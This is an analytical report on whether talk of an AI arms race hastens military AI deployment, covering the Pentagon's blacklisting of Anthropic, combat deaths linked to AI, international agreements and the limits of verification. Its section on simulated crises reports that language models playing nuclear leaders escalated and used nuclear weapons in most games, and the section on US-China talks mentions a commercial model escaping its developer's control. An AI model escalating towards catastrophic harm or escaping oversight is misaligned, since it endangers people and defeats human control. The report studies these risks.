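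On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth gave it six months to hand over its work and ordered the Pentagon to bar contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quotes his explanation that American forces would never be hostage to the "ideological whims of Big Tech".

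The Pentagon soon softened its position on contractors. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the formal designation in early March barred them from using Claude in their military work, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they could still use it in other projects. A company that built both missiles and airliners could therefore keep using Claude for the airliners.

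The courts then disagreed about the designation. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled it unlawful. According to SiliconANGLE, the Pentagon had alleged that Anthropic kept "backdoor access" to models installed in national security systems. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that Lin noted the Pentagon had continued to seek work with the company, which was not "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

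A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist of Anthropic days later. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described an administration divided over the company. In late September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

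Supporters of the race explanation can point out that the Pentagon rejected a supplier's limit on autonomous weapons, and that the January strategy had already required contracts to allow "any lawful use". A ministry that fears losing a race has a reason to reject limits that its rival may not face.

But blacklisting Anthropic was an odd way to move faster, because the Pentagon was giving up the model it already used on secret networks while American forces were using it in the war with Iran. In mid-March its top AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that it would take more than a month to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). It would have been quicker to keep Claude and accept two limits on uses that the Pentagon said were already forbidden. The reasons officials gave suggest that control over suppliers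 mattered more to them than speed against China. They may have thought a short delay worthwhile if it discouraged other companies from setting limits.

The dispute may have sped up approvals for Anthropic's competitors. By May the Pentagon had agreed to bring products from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, into its secret and top-secret networks. ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, a Reuters story, described a faster process since the falling-out. The need to replace Claude during a war explains this more directly than competition with China does. A faster approval can also be just as careful, since officials can save months by doing checks at the same time or hiring more people to do them.

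### Testing and transparency in Britain

British governments have been less inclined than American ones to present military AI as a contest with China. Under Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, Britain agreed its data partnership with Ukraine and announced another with the United States on AI and autonomy, partly to help the two countries' forces work together. Britain also faces a NATO target of spending 3.5 per cent of GDP on core defence by 2035. The war in Ukraine and pressure from allies can therefore explain much of Britain's haste.

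Race language can appear in an argument for more caution. In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) describe Britain as one of many countries "racing to invest" in military AI, but warn that rapid investment without safeguards such as mandatory testing could undermine the security it is supposed to provide. They want the government to invest in these safeguards and be more open about how the armed forces use AI.

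*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raises similar concerns about secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. Secrecy also makes the British evidence hard to interpret. If the Ministry of Defence does not publish how long it tests AI systems or how often they fail, outsiders cannot tell whether testing has become shorter, or why. Some of those details would help an enemy, but the ministry could publish how many systems have completed independent trials without revealing their weaknesses.

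### Deaths linked to AI in combat

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. According to Cole and Wilkinson, the drone was fully autonomous, and this was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. "No human involvement" presumably refers to the choice of target, since somebody had to launch the drone. The deaths are better established than the software's role. Investigators may be able to show that the drone was capable of choosing its own targets, but it is harder to prove that it did so in this attack.

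The facts are less certain about an American strike on a school during the war with Iran. Cole and Wilkinson cite allegations that the strike relied on out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people checking its work failed to catch the error. A United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime. That standard of proof is lower than the one a criminal court would need. American forces also used Claude in the Iran campaign, but that does not show that it had any part in choosing the school.

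If the allegations are right, the failure involved more than the algorithm, and a human analyst using the same old records might have made the same mistake. Testing only whether the software could recognise a building would have missed the problem, because the building was there and only its recorded use was wrong. Testers would have needed to check the whole process, including how often people updated the records.

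Speed could have made the error harder to catch. The Lowy Institute says that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, makes targeting decisions ten times faster without sacrificing judgement. That may be true if the software saves time on paperwork and searching. If it also shortens the time a person spends checking each target, that person has less chance to notice that a record is years old.

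Neither strike is good evidence about race framing. In Russia's war, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, which is reason enough to build drones that need no pilot. American forces in Iran wanted to hit targets quickly. Kempkey and colleagues argue that such wars can themselves push armed forces to deploy AI hastily, because they lack time and resources. They call this effect plausible but highly conditional.

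### Language models in simulated crises

Haste would be most dangerous in a nuclear crisis. In a 2026 experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models used nuclear weapons in most of the games, threats led to further escalation more often than to concessions, and no model chose to give in or withdraw. But a model playing a game faces no real consequences, and different instructions might have produced different behaviour. The experiment is a good reason not to let today's models make nuclear decisions, but it cannot show whether governments will let them. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would encourage governments, especially those of weaker states that are losing ground, to automate these decisions. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. Several nuclear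 powers have given assurances that they will not hand such decisions to AI.

### What would show that framing was the cause

A convincing case that race framing made a state deploy AI too soon would need four kinds of evidence:

- **A change in practice:** a particular system that entered service earlier than planned, or a test that somebody shortened or skipped.
- **A motive:** minutes, memos or testimony showing that the people who made the decision thought they were in a race and acted on that belief.
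- **A comparison:** similar systems that went through longer testing where officials did not believe in a race.
- **A separate effect of the framing:** a reason to think that officials were responding to the idea of a race and not simply to new information about a rival's weapons.

Evidence that race language itself makes states deploy faster is difficult to find. If American officials hurry because they have intelligence about Chinese plans for Taiwan, they may well talk about a race, but they would probably have hurried anyway. A clearer case would be one in which officials started talking about a race and shortened testing while the intelligence stayed the same.

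| Decision | Reasons that officials gave | Known effect on checks | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts to the test office, 2025 | Speed, savings and "America First" | Fewer staff and fewer programmes overseen | Cuts to government spending |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | An "AI arms race" with unnamed adversaries | A board may waive some rules; its use of this power is mostly unknown | Better commercial models; the war in Ukraine |
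| Blacklisting of Anthropic, 2026 | Control over suppliers and "backdoor access" | Removed one company's limits on use; no known change in testing | Political hostility to Anthropic |
| British partnership with Ukraine, 2026 | Access to battlefield data | None known | The threat from Russia |

The January strategy comes closest to showing that race language has sped up deployment, because it contains both the motive and an order. But it does not identify a weapon that the forces received with less testing as a result. The cuts to the test office are measurable, but there is no sign that the race motivated them. Nobody has systematically compared states inside and outside the race, and the obvious examples suggest that war alone is enough to speed up deployment. Russia and Ukraine have both deployed autonomous drones quickly, though neither has a realistic chance of beating the United States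 and China in an AI race.

That does not rule out an effect from race language, because a belief can influence a decision without appearing in the official reasons. An official who wants to remove a safety rule may find it easier to justify the change by citing efficiency than by citing fear of China. Wars and race language can also reinforce each other, since a general who has seen drones succeed in Ukraine will find it easier to believe that the fastest country will win.

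Congress could get much better evidence than the public now has by asking for a list of every rule the Pentagon's board has waived, the reason for each waiver, and the planned and actual length of trials before and after January 2026. If trials became shorter for AI systems meant for a war with China but stayed the same for comparable systems, the critics would have a much stronger case.

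## International agreements on military AI

An agreement on testing could help two states if each cuts its tests short because it expects the other to. The United States, China and Britain have not signed such a treaty. They have endorsed voluntary principles, made a few promises about nuclear weapons and agreed to more talks. Britain has endorsed the most, while the United States has withdrawn its support from some efforts.

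### Voluntary principles

The US State Department issued its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain but not China. These states agree to check that AI weapons are lawful, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test each system for a clearly defined purpose, and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the State Department removed this in November. The declaration provides for no inspections or penalties.

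The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general "Call to Action". The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" with principles on international law, human control and accountability.

The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was supposed to put these principles into practice. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) asks states to link each system to the uses for which they have tested it, train soldiers before they use it in operations, and keep records that investigators can follow after an accident. It also suggests that states visit each other's facilities, hold joint exercises and arrange ways to communicate in a crisis. But much of the wording is weak. States need only "consider" assessing the risks before they deploy a system, and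 they share information only where this suits their national security.

Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed the A Coruña Declaration on the day, including Britain, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45. More than 60 countries had endorsed the earlier Seoul document. RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, notes in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) that the declaration was the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China supported. The declaration also left out three of the five main recommendations of REAIM's own expert commission, including a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

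### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control, however. A president who had six minutes to approve a launch recommended by software would still be making the decision, even with no time to question the recommendation.

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022. It covered every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, which seems to include analysing early-warning data. China has made no equivalent joint promise about early warning.

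According to RSIS, all the nuclear-armed states then voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. RSIS thinks they do not want others to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. The American and Chinese governments had accepted the principle in a sentence they wrote themselves, but they did not support it in a resolution that other countries could build on.

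### American and Chinese talks in 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

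The channel may have little to do with weapons. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said each side should be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That could cover a commercial model escaping its developer's control, but not obviously a military drone crossing a border. The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

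Neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after a warning. The next round of the dialogue was due in November but had not taken place by the middle of the month. Academics from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, run a separate, unofficial dialogue on AI and security. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, discussed the unofficial dialogue at the Spanish summit as a way to build confidence.

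### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. The Assembly passed the first in December 2023, with the United States and Britain voting for it and China abstaining. The United States voted against a later one in 2025.

The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before such weapons were widely used. But its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule.

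Before the review conference of November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates then weakened the text:

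| Stage | What states would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates understood |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2am on Saturday | "Negotiate" an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
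| About 3.30am | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the same outcome. States will spend 2027 and 2028 working on a document that may contain no legal obligations.

China has said for years that it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines the banned weapons very narrowly. A Chinese proposal from 2022 lists features such as killing indiscriminately and being impossible to stop once launched. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so a ban using this definition would place almost no limits on China. British governments have generally argued that existing humanitarian law is enough.

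### Where each country stands

None of these agreements is legally binding.

| Agreement or vote | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration, 2023 | Issued it | Not endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Endorsed |
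| First UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | For | Abstained | For |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Promised with Britain and France in 2022 and with China in 2024 | Promised with the United States in 2024 | Promised with the United States and France in 2022 |
| UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, 2025 | Against or abstained | Against or abstained | Against or abstained |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Not involved |
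| Geneva mandate for 2027–2028 | Accepted after opposing a stronger one | Accepted | Accepted |

### Why inspectors would struggle with software

Arms control has worked best for large objects that take a long time to build. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year and count the warheads on a missile. To cheat, a state had to build and hide extra missiles.

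A treaty could require a person to approve every drone strike, but the same drone could carry one program that waits for approval and another that does not. Inspectors could check that a drone's software matched the version they had approved by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from files. If 50 of an army's 1,000 drones carried forbidden software, inspectors who checked 50 at random would have about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one. However, the army could comply during the inspection and install the forbidden software the next day.

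Inspectors would also struggle to judge the software, because a trained AI model consists of billions of numbers and even its developers cannot reliably predict what it will do in a new situation. Its owner would be reluctant to show it to a rival, who could look for ways to fool it. If a state promised to destroy a model, nobody could prove that it had not kept a copy.

### Limits that outsiders could check

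Agreements on behaviour avoid many of these problems. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would stop making mock attacks on each other and would signal their intentions. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or their capabilities. Each navy could see a violation as it happened, and officers from both sides met every year to discuss complaints. A similar agreement on AI could require autonomous drones to keep a set distance from the other side's ships, whatever software the drones run.

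| Type of limit | Example | What outsiders could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Autonomous drones stay a set distance from foreign warships | Radar and video records of encounters | Says nothing about use in a war |
| Testing standards | Independent trials before a weapon enters service | Published procedures, or observers at some trials | A state can stage an easy trial or change the software later |
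| Nuclear command | A person makes every decision to launch | Very little, because launch procedures are secret | Relies on leaders' own wish to stay in control |
| Incident hotline | Each side warns the other about accidents | Whether anyone answers, including in regular test calls | The other side may not believe the message |
| Capability | No military model above a certain level of ability | Chips and data centres, but not the models themselves | Most chips are civilian, and better software gets more from each one |

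A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions is almost impossible to verify, but governments have a strong reason to keep it. No leader gains from a computer that can start a nuclear war without human approval, except perhaps one who fears that an enemy's first strike would kill everyone able to order retaliation.

Limits on capability would do the most to slow military AI competition, but they are the hardest to enforce. Inspectors would have to monitor commercial data centres, because an army could train or run its models there. Companies would resist this, and inspectors could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. An agreement on capability would also require the country with the better models to give up part of its lead, whereas a hotline requires almost no concessions from either side.

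### Why governments refused

Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said at the Spanish summit that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. He also said that how fast Russia and China were moving made it urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use. The Netherlands, Britain and Ukraine all signed, so fear of a rival does not always make a government refuse.

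Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had also made some countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even voluntary ones. Waldersee's report includes no explanation from the American or Chinese government.

The United States endorsed the first two REAIM documents, in 2023 and 2024, but not the third, which came after a change of government. A general dislike of international commitments explains the refusal at least as well as fear of falling behind China. Less than four weeks before the Spanish summit, Hegseth had issued the AI strategy that put speed first, which fits the fear explanation. But the rivalry was already intense in 2023 and 2024, so fear cannot easily explain the change in position. The third REAIM document would also hardly have slowed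 the Pentagon down, since it leaves almost every decision to each state.

In Geneva, fear of losing an advantage is a more plausible motive because binding rules could have banned weapons that the major powers want. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop them. The governments themselves gave other reasons. American diplomats have long said that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. A government could use either argument to avoid admitting that it wants the weapons.

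Fear was more clearly the motive for withdrawals from the landmine treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, saying they needed mines to defend themselves against Russia. They had accepted the ban when an invasion seemed unlikely.

### Whether limited agreements prevent accidents

Supporters of limited agreements argue that neither side wants accidents, and that many come from confusion or carelessness. If an American drone strays towards a Chinese ship because its navigation has failed, a quick call could stop the captain from treating it as an attack. Common testing standards could also help allies, since British soldiers may depend on American targeting software they did not test. By sharing incident reports, one army could warn another about a fault before it causes deaths there.

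Sceptics reply that voluntary rules restrain only states that would have been careful anyway. Britain already had policies on legal reviews and dependable AI, so endorsing the Spanish document probably changed little. The American record also supports the sceptics. The United States wrote a declaration that calls for rigorous testing, and two years later Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office by about half. The cut did not clearly break the declaration, which sets no minimum staffing level for testing.

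A promise can still help officials who want to keep a safeguard, because they can cite their government's public commitment to it. Such a promise is more useful in a country where legislators and journalists can challenge the government than in China, where few people can.

Tariq Rauf, a former official at the UN's nuclear agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that states that want stronger rules might also write a treaty without the major powers if the Geneva process stays blocked. They could follow the "Oslo Process", in which governments negotiated a ban on cluster bombs outside the UN convention. The United States, China and Russia never joined that ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons that all three ignored could discourage smaller countries from buying them, but would not directly limit the armies most likely to build them.

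The sceptics' objection applies much less to hotlines, which can help a reckless state as well as a careful one. A government that has rushed a drone into service has more accidents to explain, and its rival has just as much reason to want an explanation. However, the other government may not answer. China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.
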